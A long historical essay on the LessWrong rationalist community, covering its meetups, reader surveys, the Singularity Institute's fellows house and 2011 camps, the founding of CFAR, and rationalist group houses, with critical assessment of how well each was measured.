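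The notices also don't include attendance, and a new group could be very small. On January 15, 2012, a reader in Philadelphia commented that at least three people planned to meet that afternoon, then later updated the number to one. But Philadelphia had a regular meetup by November 2013.

No series of attendance figures survives for Marin, Cambridge, Seattle or London, though six people came to London's first meetup in 2009. In Washington, attendance grew from at most three people a week to between seven and ten, according to Maia's *Meetup Cookbook*, a guide based on running that group. *Excessive Navel Gazing*, a 2014 report on Vancouver, counted 56 members on the group's Facebook page, 32 of whom had been to a meetup in person. The group met about twice a month, usually in a bagel shop. When the hosts moved some meetups to their own homes, more people came and the conversations became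 longer and deeper, much as they had in New York.

One organizer described a three-year-old group with about twenty people on its mailing list. Four to seven people usually came, from the same dozen, and the most that had ever come was nine. The organizer thought it had been more a discussion group for philosophy and science fiction than a rationalist community. When the members began to coordinate their announcements and invite more people, attendance rose to at least ten. Berkeley's attendance of 40 was therefore exceptional, and a typical meetup would have fit around a large table.

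New groups kept appearing. In December 2013, *New LW Meetups* (2013) announced first meetings, or the first in over a year, in Mumbai, Newcastle, Utrecht and Leipzig. The Leipzig group opened with a solstice celebration, a custom borrowed from New York, where Arnold had held his first two years earlier. Meetups have since spread beyond LessWrong. *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025) listed gatherings in more than 180 cities for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Its author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, had been a prominent writer on LessWrong.

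### How many readers went

LessWrong surveyed its readers in each of the three years and always included meetups, but the possible answers changed.

| Year | People who took the survey | Answer | Number and share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | Had attended a LessWrong meetup | 231 (23.4%) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Had been to one | 320 (27%) |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Had gone once or a few times | 307 (18.8%) |
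| 2013 | 1,636 | Went regularly | 159 (9.7%) |

The 2011 percentage is a little high for 231 people out of 1,090, so it probably excludes those who skipped the question. The two answers for 2013 add up to 28.5%. The share of readers who had ever been to a meetup therefore rose only slightly over the three years, and most of those who had been to one by 2013 had gone a few times at most.

If the 159 regulars had all belonged to the 20 places with regular meetups that autumn, there would have been an average of about eight in each. That is close to the figures from Washington and elsewhere, but it is only a rough check, because some regulars lived in other places and many people never took the survey. The organizer of the 2012 survey knew people whose lives revolved around the community but who hadn't heard about the survey until he mentioned it, including one who mostly just went to meetups.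 The surveys may therefore miss some of the most committed members, though the people who answered were probably keener on LessWrong than the average visitor to the site.

### The organizers' booklet

In 2012 Kaj Sotala, a regular writer on LessWrong, wrote almost all of a manual for meetup organizers. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, supplied instructions and some early research. Sotala spent a week and a half on a first version and posted it in March as *[Draft] How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup*. After several rounds of comments, he announced the finished 33-page booklet in *How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup*. He had consulted more than a dozen organizers for it. The institute linked to the booklet in its winter fundraiser that year, so it evidently regarded helping meetups as part of its work.

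The booklet begins with reasons to start a group, then covers choosing a venue, announcing the meetup and finding something to talk about. For existing groups, it describes six roles under the heading "How to build your team of heroes": organizer, welcomer, learning coach, content provider, visionary and networker. Other parts cover conflicts between members, keeping people by being a social group, and long-term projects.

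Sotala's best advice about first meetings came from a reader who had started a group in an unlikely place and warned that a friendly group takes time to develop and that formality can get in the way. Sotala agreed and added a passage to the booklet. He wrote that an organizer who assigns roles at once, imposes a lot of structure or cuts off every digression may put people off or just look silly. It can be better to let people get to know each other first and then agree on changes. He also moved the chapter on the six roles to follow the one on starting a group.

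Another reader asked how a group with very few committed members could gain momentum. Sotala called this an excellent suggestion and asked for ideas. People proposed putting up fliers at universities, approaching student societies, and bringing friends who had never read the site. One person thought that a group with many visitors and few regulars had a more basic problem, since most of its visitors were evidently not getting much out of it.

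The booklet could not do much about the shortage of organizers. Groups often relied on one or two people to turn up every week. As late as 2017, one organizer who ran a group with a partner, and recommended sharing the work, said the meetup was usually canceled when both of them were on vacation.

Several readers praised the booklet, and one who had been planning meetups for months promised to use it. Another said it seemed like a generic guide for people who know each other only online, and suggested renaming it so that any internet forum could use it. The suggestion was meant to be helpful, but it is also a fair criticism, because most of the advice would have suited any hobby club. The claim that meetups taught people to reason better rested on the games and exercises.

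### What people did at meetups

The finished booklet described nearly 20 games and exercises, most of which Sotala had not tried. He admitted this in *Help come up with better meetup activity descriptions*, after someone asked him to make the activities sound more fun. At first he thought he was stuck because it felt dishonest to praise games he had never played. Then he found he couldn't write anything good about Zendo either, though he had played it and liked it. In Zendo, one player invents a secret rule about arrangements of small pieces, and the others try to discover it by building arrangements and asking whether they fit.

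#### Paranoid debating

Londoners had played paranoid debating in 2009, using a question about the Mexican maize harvest, and readers in Boston had tried it too. Each player secretly draws a card, and whoever gets the red one becomes the saboteur. The players then argue until they settle on an answer. They learn how easily a confident liar can sway them, but they may also learn to distrust honest people.

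In one version, the group gives a probability distribution over possible answers instead of a single number. Each honest player then scores the logarithm of the probability density the group gave to the true answer, and the saboteur scores the negative of that. A reader noticed that this scoring depends on the choice of units. Suppose the group spreads its probability evenly between 10 million and 30 million tonnes, and the true answer lies in that range. Measured in millions of tonnes, the density is 1/20, and its natural logarithm is about −3. Measured in tonnes, the density is 1/20,000,000, and its natural logarithm is about −16.8. The saboteur would earn about 3 points in the first case and about 16.8 in the second for the same performance.

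The reader proposed subtracting the average score of all the groups that answered the same question. Changing the units adds the same amount to every score, so the subtraction removes it. With that correction, a club could have tracked its scores from month to month to see whether its members were improving.

#### Biased Pandemic

Pandemic is a board game in which players work together to stop outbreaks of disease. In *Biased Pandemic*, each player also acts out a cognitive bias, which the others try to guess. A correct guess removes the bias. Readers discussed adapting the idea to Arkham Horror, another cooperative game, where each new setback would give a player a bias. One reader criticized Pandemic itself as a one-person game that four people happen to play. That works if everyone is equally good, but otherwise the strongest player can end up making the decisions.

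The group in Buffalo, New York, applied the same idea to board games in general. According to *Meetup Buffalo LW Biased Boardgaming*, players would draw a bias from a deck and play their turn under its influence. Anyone who didn't know how to act out a bias could ask the group to explain it and then draw another.

These games probably helped people remember the names of biases, but they are less likely to have helped anyone resist one. A player who draws the overconfidence card will exaggerate the bias, and the other players are looking for it. In ordinary life, nobody is assigned a bias to act out, and the person who has one is usually the last to notice it.

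#### Goals and rejection

Some exercises took place outside the meetup. In rejection therapy, people make requests that strangers will probably refuse, in order to become less afraid of rejection. The booklet included it, and in *Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians* Yudkowsky used the name for his efforts to give away subway cards. The exercise costs little money and is easy to understand, and a shy person can tell whether it is working by whether the next request is easier to make.

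LessWrong's page of tips also recommended goal-setting. In New York, members set weekly goals and had to answer for them in front of the group. This was the activity most closely connected to daily life, and it would have been the easiest to record, since a goal is either met or missed. Even good records would have been incomplete, though, because members who repeatedly missed their goals had good reason to stay away.

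### Women at meetups

Most meetups had few women because LessWrong had few. Women were 8.4% of survey respondents in 2011, about three times their share in 2009, and around 10% in 2012 and 2013.

This is the background to the complaint about men "swarming" around women, which a reader made in the comments on Yudkowsky's letter to New York. The reader did not think the men meant any harm, and later edited the comment, asking everyone to disregard it.

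The reader from London who had not seen swarming added that the women in the group would know better, and the man who admitted to joining in wasn't sure how much of a problem it was. Another reader had been to a single meetup with five people, where the one woman was married to another guest. He guessed that swarming needed a larger crowd, doubted that anyone could prevent it, and thought men should try to be less creepy without being less interested.

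The most useful answer came from a reader who drew on experience outside LessWrong and wrote that some people enjoy a lot of attention, while others find it exhausting and may not come back. If so, the women who disliked it most would have been missing from later meetups, and an organizer who asked the remaining women would have been reassured. The thread has the same weakness, since it mostly records what onlookers saw, and a man made the complaint that started it.

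Judging by the 2011 survey, the problem was likely even if everyone had good manners. About a third of the men were single and looking for a partner, compared with 19% of the women, which comes to roughly 320 of the 972 men and 17 of the 92 women. Not all of them were looking for the opposite sex, and not all of them went to meetups, but the imbalance is too large for this to matter much. A woman who went to a meetup only for the discussion could expect a good deal of attention from men who were also hoping to find a partner.

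LessWrong's page of meetup tips included Ryan's advice about making women welcome, but organizers could do little to change the ratio of women to men while they recruited mainly from the website. This was one reason New York's growth through friends looked attractive to other groups. The surveys show little change in the share of women on the site between 2012 and 2013, and they did not report meetup attendance separately for men and women.

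### Did the meetups make anyone happier or more rational?

When Sotala published his booklet, a reader asked whether anyone had tried to test how meetups affected people's happiness or their "instrumental rationality", meaning their skill at achieving their goals. The only person who answered pointed to surveys with questions about meetup attendance, well-being and reasoning. Nobody in the thread knew of an experiment.

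There is fairly good evidence that the meetups led to friendships. In her guide, Maia credited the Washington meetups with "many lasting friendships", and the organizers had designed them for people who were somewhat socially awkward and often new to meeting other readers in person. In Vancouver, the hosts' parties became social gatherings for members and their wider circle. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, 53 people, or 3.3% of respondents, said they had dated someone they met through the community, and another 66 had dated someone who joined it in some other way. People can also report with reasonable accuracy whether they have made friends.

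Even so, the reports come mostly from organizers, who spent the most time with the group and had the most reason to think it worthwhile. Sloan was an exception, an organizer who found that eight months of popular meetups had given him few real friends. His experience suggests that the benefit depended on small groups that met often. It may also have depended on how much of a social life people already had. For someone who had just moved to a city and knew nobody, a weekly meetup with eight strangers who shared their interests was worth a lot, but almost any club could have provided the same thing.

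Evidence that meetups improved people's reasoning is much weaker. The surveys did test readers on calibration, which means being right about as often as one expects to be. The 2011 survey asked what year Newton's *Principia* was published, and readers did well. On average they were 34% confident of their answers, and 42% were right.

Readers judged their own accuracy badly in the next two years' surveys. In 2012 they had to guess, to within 20 years, the birth year of Thomas Bayes, the English minister whose theorem many of them treated as the foundation of good reasoning. Among those who were about 50% sure, only 17% were right. The organizer found that about 210 people who had been in the community for at least two years and had earned at least 100 points from other readers' votes did just as badly. In 2013 readers were overconfident again, this time about the population of Europe, and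 so was a group of 162 who had read most of the Sequences and had more than 500 points. For another question in the same survey, respondents gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Only 53.5% of the ranges did.

These results are less damning than they look. Each survey asked only one factual question, and a single misleading question can fool everybody at once, so the answers are weak evidence of how well the same people would do on a hundred. Readers raised this excuse in 2012, but it became less convincing when the same thing happened again in 2013. The surveys also compared people by their time on the site, their reading and their points, not by whether they went to meetups. Still, calibration was the skill that the community could measure best and that the organizer of the surveys thought easiest to train, and one of the booklet's games was about it. If regular practice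 at meetups had made a large difference, the most experienced readers, many of whom had been to a meetup, should have shown some sign of it.

Another result from 2012 is more favorable. The survey included a question from an earlier study of reasoning, in which 22% of participants had answered it correctly. Among the third of LessWrong readers with the weakest ties to the site, 75% got it right, compared with 93% among the third with the strongest ties. Controlling for a measure of intelligence reduced the difference from 18 percentage points to 16.

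LessWrong may have taught these readers something, or people who liked such puzzles may have stayed longer. The readers may also have recognized the question, since the site often discussed famous experiments on bias. Someone who has read about a puzzle can solve it without reasoning any better about a job or a marriage. And the gap concerns ties to LessWrong as a whole, so it could come from reading the Sequences rather than from attending meetups.

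It is impossible to tell which of these explanations is right without a control group. People who go to meetups differ from those who don't, which could bias a survey in either direction. If lonely readers are the most likely to go, the survey will show that people at meetups are unhappy, even if every one of them is happier than before. The meetups will look better than they are if confident and sociable readers are the most likely to go.

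Some members wanted better records. In December 2012, Lin (2012) offered in *Proposal* to keep a log of who came to the Washington meetups and what they did there, and perhaps to publish the data on LessWrong. He expected people to worry about privacy, so he promised to remove the names and keep only the number present if even one person objected. Only a log with names could have shown who stopped coming, which is the main thing missing from the accounts of New York.

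A real test would not have needed much more. Sloan had 40 people in Berkeley and a new series of weekly dinners. He could have invited 20 of them at random, asked the other 20 to wait two months, and then had everyone rate their happiness from one to ten, a measure Yudkowsky had said in 2009 was good enough for averages. Two groups of 20 would have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If people's ratings typically differed from the average by about two points, the dinners would have had to raise happiness by more than a point for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. But Ryan had promised that newcomers would be drastically happier, and two groups of 20 should have been enough to detect an effect that large.

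## How did the Singularity Institute's house turn readers into staff?

In the summer of 2009, the Singularity Institute had 15 readers living and working together in a big house in Santa Clara that became known as Benton House. Other Bay Area readers came there to meet them that July. Over the next two and a half years, the institute filled several posts with people who had started as volunteers. One of them became its executive director within nine months of first contacting the institute.

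### Room, board and no salary

Anna Salamon, a member of the institute's staff, turned the summer program into a year-round one that December. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009), she invited readers to apply at any time. Fellows stayed for one week to three months. The institute paid for their room and board, and for their flights if needed, but gave them no other money. Applicants sent a short e-mail about why they were interested and what they could do.

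Salamon wanted people who got things done, seriously tried to be rational, and were passionate about reducing existential risk. Her long list of other useful traits included legal training, experience running large events, and any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help someone notice what the institute was missing.

She knew of capable people who had never written to the institute because they doubted their own ability. She wrote that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it", and asked them to let the institute be the one to say no. This was sensible recruiting, because an extra application takes little time to read, but it also put a good deal of moral pressure on anyone hesitating.

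Salamon handled the early applications, and Jasen Murray, who had kept the New York meetups going, later ran the program.

The projects on offer ranged from decision theory to improving LessWrong's wiki. Fellows could write academic papers on how quickly AI might improve itself, plan a popular book, or work on The Uncertain Future, a website that calculated what a user's probability estimates implied about the arrival of advanced AI. In practice they did whatever needed doing. A software developer from Sweden used five weeks of vacation in 2009 to work on papers and on the website for the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Another visitor, who stayed for a month in 2010, taught someone to program in C, proofread, helped with a grant application, and drafted a paper about AI and Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use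 it to control something.

That spring Yudkowsky came to the house looking for people to sit with him while he wrote his book on rationality, because he had slowed down without the constant feedback he used to get from blog readers. With one of the fellows beside him, he beat his record for words written in a day.

### Mike Blume's route to the house

The fellow was Kaj Sotala, who later wrote the booklet for meetup organizers. He kept a diary of his stay, and *Travel diary, days 38-47* (2010) includes his interview with Mike Blume, who had been at the program since its first summer. The two were housemates and the conversation was friendly, so it is better evidence of how Blume understood his choices than of how well the program worked.

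Blume had been studying for a PhD in experimental particle physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara. His roommate told him to read the web comic *xkcd*, which led him to Reddit, where people were linking to Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias. Blume still considered himself a Christian and found the essays very uncomfortable. He had already thought through the arguments about God but had stopped because atheism frightened him. Reading about self-deception convinced him that he already knew the answer.

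He kept reading and moved to LessWrong when it opened. He wrote posts there asking how to raise rationalist children and how honest to be with people who wish us ill. Readers' votes made him one of the site's higher-ranked authors. He was only vaguely aware that Yudkowsky worked on AI.

Then Salamon passed through Santa Barbara with a friend, Steve Rayhawk, and proposed a meetup. The next day she talked with Blume about existential risk. She argued that billions of lives were at stake, so a person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe did as much good, on average, as someone who definitely saved millions. Blume asked the physics office for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara for the summer. By the time of the interview, he no longer considered himself a PhD student.

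The arithmetic was correct, since the world had almost seven billion people and a thousandth of that is about seven million. But the conclusion depended on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody had measured. If one more volunteer improved humanity's chances by one in a trillion, the same calculation would give less than a hundredth of a life. Blume also couldn't use the calculation to determine whether he would do more good in Santa Clara than in a laboratory.

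He spent much of his first year finding out how he could be useful. He helped with a paper that summer, learned some economics and enjoyed the mathematics, but concluded that others were much more productive writers. Then he looked after the computers and set up a private copy of LessWrong where the fellows could discuss projects, as well as a network for people working elsewhere. By the spring of 2010 he was handing that job over to Louie Helm and helping Rolf Nelson build Honest AI, a website that would collect the most persuasive reviews for and against popular science books. He hoped the experience would help him get a steady programming job. He thought he could probably use the salary to pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

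#### Life in the house

Blume found living with so many people surprisingly easy. Sometimes the dishes didn't get done, but there were interesting conversations at all hours, and he liked being able to put some food in a pot and feed ten people. When he arrived, the house had one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive. He got his license at 24 so he could help.

Sotala said that fellows were basically free to do whatever they wanted, and that he and some others had found this hard to adapt to, though he had come to prefer it. The house had just begun using a points system that gave fellows a rough guide to which projects were most valuable, but they still chose their own work. Blume thought the system "pretty nifty" but hadn't used it. Sotala left the details for a later entry, so the interview does not cover who set the point values or what anyone did with the points.

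When Sotala asked about the program's purpose, Blume repeated a comparison of the house to a university made by Michael Vassar, the institute's president. Blume said its main job was to make people more capable and rational, and more aware of how hard the problem of existential risk is. In his view, every available strategy meant handing the problem to somebody else. Yudkowsky hoped to hand it to a smarter mind of his own design. The fellows could hand it to a large community of capable people who would think of new solutions, and Blume said the program should "seed that community". He thought it did this well but needed better ways to make people disciplined and productive, which he had always found difficult himself.

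Sotala also asked about the future of AI, the question that had changed Blume's life. Blume, who had come to the house after reading essays on how people fool themselves, answered that people smarter than he was seemed to put the chance of human extinction at something like 60%, and he was content to rely on them. He called this trust in his friends "aumanncy", after Robert Aumann, who proved that two rational people with the same starting assumptions can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The theorem is a poor reason to adopt an estimate that is going around a shared house, because if several housemates got the figure from the same person, their agreement adds very little evidence.

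### What became of the fellows

The easiest fellows to trace are those who joined the institute. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Luke Muehlhauser said that the institute had hired three people at the end of the summer of 2011. Helm became director of development. Carl Shulman, who had worked on papers with fellows in 2009, became a researcher, as did Muehlhauser, who had been an unpaid fellow for a few months. Helm and Shulman had both done a lot of volunteer work before they were hired. Vassar was starting a medical company, so the institute soon needed a new head and chose Muehlhauser.

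Among the others, Blume was looking for work in software, and the Swedish developer had come during a vacation from his job. Nobody seems to have published what became of all 15 people from the summer of 2009, or of everyone who came in 2010, so the share who joined the institute, founded something or left the field is unknown. The 2011 hires are only the successes, and they could have happened even if most fellows had gone home and never thought about AI again.

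The program was probably useful mainly as a long, cheap trial period for the people the institute hired. Muehlhauser said that the institute promoted people who were hard-working, competent, committed to its aims and able to get along with others, however recently they had arrived. Staff can judge these qualities after working and eating with someone for a few months, and would learn much less from an interview. But such a program is open only to people who can live without pay for weeks or months, and it favors those who are pleasant to live with, though neither quality has much to do with talent for research.

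Some of these people might have joined the institute anyway. Shulman, for example, was already a regular at its events in 2009. Muehlhauser's case is better evidence that the program made a difference. While living in Los Angeles, he assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even for an unpaid place, until Helm talked him into it over Skype. As an intern, he spent more than a hundred hours preparing the institute's first strategic plan. In the video, he gave viewers the same advice Salamon had given in 2009, to get in touch and let the institute say no.

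Besides the house, the institute drew support from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction Yudkowsky was writing about a hero who reasons like a scientist. Muehlhauser credited it with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the institute's 2011 summer appeal, and with bringing in several valuable people.

The institute's tax filings don't show what the program cost because they group its expenses with those of other activities, including the Singularity Summit. A reader of Salamon's 2009 announcement guessed at the cost, asking whether it was about $1,000 a month for each fellow. At that price, 15 people would have cost $45,000 for three months.

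### The 2011 camps

The institute planned to leave the Santa Clara house after November 2010 for a larger, more permanent place in Berkeley, but the move took a while. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, a reader who hoped to visit in January 2011 asked exactly where the house was. Another reader explained that the program was in temporary quarters.

That spring Murray announced a different kind of program for the summer. *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) described ten weeks of training, from early June to the middle of August, with classes, meditation and exercise six days a week. The institute would again pay for everything, including flights. Participants would practice betting at the right odds. They would also learn to draw, to get used to noticing details and to see that they could learn a skill that looked like magic. At the end some would go to Burning Man, a festival in the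 Nevada desert. Murray promised to run A/B tests, in which different people get different training, and to track which activities worked best.

One reader calculated that the ten-week boot camp would take 660 hours at the pace of army basic training. A standard college course has about 42 hours of classes, so the camp would need as much material as 15 courses. The reader advised running a one-week camp first and listed what might go wrong in ten weeks, including running out of material and losing an instructor to burnout. Another reader asked whether participants could refuse an exercise. A third agreed that this mattered, because immersing people in a group can have effects like those of a cult.

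#### A spare week in Berkeley

The house the institute had rented for the boot camp happened to come with a free week at the beginning, so the staff used it to run a "minicamp" from May 28 to June 4. They received 112 applications for just over 20 places.

The organizers planned sixteen three-hour sessions, according to *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011). Eight were on rationality, five on social skills such as body language and dressing well, and three on existential risk. Salamon and Muehlhauser taught with Divia Melwani, one of the hosts of the weekly dinners in Mountain View. The institute paid because it wanted more capable people who could do research on existential risk, fund it or influence others. The organizers wrote that the "old" fellows program had shown this approach could work.

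In the comments, an applicant complained that the institute often never replied to people it had rejected. This person had applied to be a fellow and got an answer only after several months and some pestering. Salamon apologized for the failure, which was embarrassing because the program had urged timid readers to apply and let it say no.

Another reader wanted to come but didn't know how to describe the camp to their parents without making it sound like a cult. People suggested "summer camp" and "interning at an AI research institution". One person had told their own parents that it was a cult, then explained in more detail when they stared.

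#### Inside the boot camp

A participant in the longer camp described its first classes in *The first four days* (2011), a blog post written on June 12. For rejection therapy, the writer asked for free ice cream in at least three ice cream shops and invited several people to swap T-shirts. The writer found this fun, but some of the others asked strangers in Berkeley for money, and the writer didn't want to live in a city where people did that. In a class on eye contact, Muehlhauser had everyone stare into a partner's eyes for 15 minutes. The writer looked away five times and never understood why the skill was useful. Muehlhauser said in the comments that it helped with listening and with talking to high-status people.

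Salamon taught a game about changing one's mind. Each player guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, heard everyone else's guess and reasoning, and then guessed again before seeing the answer. The writer noticed that their own guesses changed too little in response to the others', but added that the group hadn't kept proper records. That was a missed opportunity, because each round produces two guesses per player and a true answer, and writing these down would have been enough to show whether players improved. The A/B tests Murray had promised would have been harder, because the camp had room for ten participants and comparing two groups of five can detect only a very large effect.

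The writer enjoyed living with ten bright people but was "slightly skeptical" of learning much from the lessons. Salamon answered that it helps to try an exercise wholeheartedly and judge it afterwards, because someone who keeps wondering whether a course is silly will find it harder to change how they think. She also admitted that the staff were running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programs. Her advice is reasonable for a student, but it makes it harder to find out whether the exercises work, since people who have put their doubts aside are likely to give more favorable reviews.

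Yudkowsky later considered the boot camp less of a success than the minicamp. A participant suggested that the longer camp had drawn younger people, often students, because few others could give up a summer, and that the crowded house became unpleasant after a few weeks. Another reader pointed out that neither problem explained why people would have learned less, since ten weeks should, if anything, have taught them more. The staff therefore seemed to be judging the camps by how much people enjoyed them.

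Murray resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity that Muehlhauser said was related to his passion for making people more effective. The fellows program had already shrunk. Muehlhauser had arrived as a fellow in April, when the minicamp's organizers referred to the program in the past tense. After Murray left, the institute put its effort into short camps.

### What the minicamp's participants reported

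On the last day of the minicamp, the organizers asked participants to fill in an anonymous survey and to be accurate rather than positive. They published the average scores, on a scale from zero to ten, in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (Salamon, 2012), an advertisement for the next year's camps.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
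| Has your epistemic rationality (skill at forming true beliefs) improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Are you better at modifying your emotions and dispositions? | 7 | 6.3 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 9 | 8.8 |

The ratings are good evidence that participants had a wonderful week, but not that they became more rational, because they judged their own improvement before they had gone home and tried to use it. One reader suggested that they might have mistaken being with awesome people for becoming awesome, and they did give their highest ratings to being there and to each other's company.

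Salamon had planned a better test. Participants and a comparison group completed a long survey about their income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, and were to answer it again after a year. The comparison group was biased from the start because it consisted of applicants who had passed the first screening but not the second. When a reader raised this, Salamon said that she and her colleagues had considered choosing participants at random but had decided to take the 25 they most wanted. She argued that they had not selected people for their potential to improve, and that younger applicants probably had more of it but were less likely to get in. The organizers had also recorded who came closest to admission, so that they could compare people near the cutoff. She said there had been several close calls, so this would provide a little data.

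The year passed without follow-up results. In the spring of 2012, the staff said they would do the follow-up after hiring an assistant. A boot camp participant had volunteered to do a follow-up for the camp. Readers who asked for evidence therefore got the exit survey again, with testimonials. One reader asked whether the camp could offer anything that a Christian retreat could not. To the organizers' credit, Salamon published the participants' complaints when someone asked for them.

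Some individual reports covered a longer period. Almost a year after the minicamp, a participant wrote that he dressed better, felt more relaxed around strangers and used what he had learned to make decisions at work. He said he had also deliberately changed his feelings about having children, which his wife wanted. These changes are specific, and he was well placed to notice them. But people who gained nothing had less reason to write. His wife's wishes might also have changed his mind without the camp, and he admitted that nature had probably helped.

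### A separate organization

The institute started a new organization before it had the boot camp's results. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the paperwork for what became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to July 18 to 26, 2011, about halfway through the boot camp. It was first called the Feynman Foundation, after the physicist Richard Feynman, then "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until the institute announced its present name in May 2012.

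Muehlhauser explained that the split let people support either organization, since many did not see how rationality was connected to AI. He thought it was essential to work on advanced AI because nobody could run a dozen experiments and learn from the failures. Yudkowsky also wanted to return to AI, and planned to do so full time once the new organization was running. He had been spending much of his time on rationality, and notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), a grantmaker, record that he was writing two books on it that February.

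CFAR grew out of three camps in 2012, two lasting three days and one lasting eight. Yudkowsky, Salamon and Muehlhauser taught at them with Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch, who had already taught at the boot camp. The 2012 camps still legally belonged to the institute and included a class or two on AI safety, but participants now had to pay, $650 for three days or $1,500 for eight.

Fees did not cover the cost of the camps. About five people worked full time for more than a month to prepare each one, most of them for $3,000 a month, so the staff alone cost around $15,000. Beds and meals started at about $90 a night per person, which added about $9,000 for 25 people staying the four nights that a three-day camp required. Fees from 25 people at a short camp would have brought in $16,250, leaving the institute nearly $8,000 short before it gave any scholarships. Salamon told applicants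 that prices would probably rise.

CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* later measured the effects of its workshops over a longer period. Shortly before attending, 196 people answered a survey, and 135 of them (69%) answered again about a year later. The study counted every way a workshop might have changed someone's life, including making a friend there or volunteering for CFAR afterwards. That is a fair way to measure what a workshop does for people, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the classes rather than from spending time with the other people there.

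## How did rationalist households run?

The Singularity Institute paid for Benton House and decided who stayed there. One reader remembered it as having 20 people, bunk beds and cars that anyone could borrow. In other rationalist households, the members found a place, paid the rent and chose each other. They didn't have to be useful to an employer to keep their housing, but nobody was automatically in charge, so they had to settle everything from the lease to the dishes among themselves.

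Other organizations housed people too. Leverage Research, a start-up close to the community, had its live-in headquarters in a group house in Oakland. According to the *New York Times* article *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), the first international summit on effective altruism took place there in 2013. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism had several houses for interns around Oxford. A guest who spent six weeks there in the summer of 2013 found them like normal houses, but with far more conversations about philosophy.

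The *Times* article, one of the few outside sources on the subject, also mentions rationalist group houses in New York and Boston but gives no details of how they worked. Those details come from residents, guests and people who hoped to start a house.

### The houses on record

Tortuga, in Mountain View, hosted LessWrong readers in February 2011. *South Bay Less Wrong Meetup Saturday Feb 26th* describes it as a planned community founded by Patri Friedman, with Shannon Friedman hosting that evening. The following month, Sloan listed it as the site of a new weekly meetup on Thursday evenings. The hosts asked guests to come ready to admit something they were consistently irrational about. None of these invitations mentions how many people lived at Tortuga or how many of them read LessWrong, so it may have been a broader community that provided space for the meetups.

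By July 2012 Shannon Friedman had helped start another house, this time in Berkeley, called Zendo. That December she lent two spare rooms to the organizer of a LessWrong group in Fort Collins, Colorado, and a friend. The rooms were in a house she shared with several people, probably Zendo. The organizer wanted to meet people at the Singularity Institute and CFAR, and *Berkeley visit report* describes a video call with Friedman to plan the introductions.

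Two other Berkeley houses are much less well documented. Two comments from 2013 describe how the residents of Milvia House divided the rent, but not who they were or when they moved in. Godric's Hollow comes up in the replies to *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe*, a 2017 essay about building homes for a group of friends. One reader believed that rationalists had taken over the four-unit building one apartment at a time. Another thought it had helped a lot that the landlord knew some of them and was a fan of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which would be hard to arrange on purpose. A third doubted that this was necessary, because most landlords like to rent to the friends of good tenants. Nobody gave a date, and the building may have filled up after 2013.

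The New York houses are easier to describe because their residents advertised them. Winterfell, which Arnold and four others acquired in 2012, was a three-story apartment building in Manhattan. Before the December 2012 solstice, *Winter Solstice Megameetup* told guests the house was running out of mattresses and asked them to bring sleeping bags.

In the autumn of 2013, eight members of the New York group moved into a house in Brooklyn and named it Highgarden. Like Winterfell, it took its name from a castle in George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels. It had 5,500 square feet, a driveway and secret doors. About a third of the space was on the first floor, where sliding doors could divide one large meeting area into four. The residents wrote in *Megameetup on December 13-15th, NYC* that they wanted to make the house "a genuine rationality community center". They already held a self-improvement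 meetup there every other Sunday. For the solstice weekend, they offered visitors beds or floor space and planned an afternoon of talks, including one on effective altruism.

Most of these houses are on record because they invited people in. Residents who just wanted cheap rent and pleasant company had no reason to announce themselves on LessWrong, so the number of households is unknown. The named houses were probably more sociable than the rest.

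### Finding a house together

Zendo's founders had to move fast. Shannon Friedman (2012), in *Tips for Starting Group Houses*, explained that good places in Berkeley could be rented within a day, partly because of rent control. She had set up an alert for new listings and called within an hour of this one appearing. While she was viewing the house, someone else offered the manager a down payment. Friedman handed over completed applications and credit reports for the whole group, and she was fairly sure this was why they got it. She estimated that each room cost $200 to $300 a month less than in similar places nearby. She thanked Yudkowsky and Louie Helm, who worked for the institute, for help with the search, so even a house its members rented themselves could depend on people from the institute.

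She thought most attempts at shared housing failed because the members wanted different things without realizing it. If one person wants a pretty house and another a cheap one, each will veto the other's choices. Her own housemates had agreed, at her request, to share the cost of a maid and a hot tub and to keep a kitchen suited to a paleo diet. When the hot tub went over budget, she asked everyone for the most they were willing to spend and finished it for less than that. For other purchases, she suggested letting people pay what the purchase was worth to them, so that one reluctant housemate could not block it.

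One reader replied that agreeing on rules at the start was not enough, because somebody would eventually break them or interpret them differently, and the house would need a way to deal with that. Friedman accepted this. Her own solution was to rely on goodwill as little as possible, for instance by paying the housekeeper to look after the hot tub.

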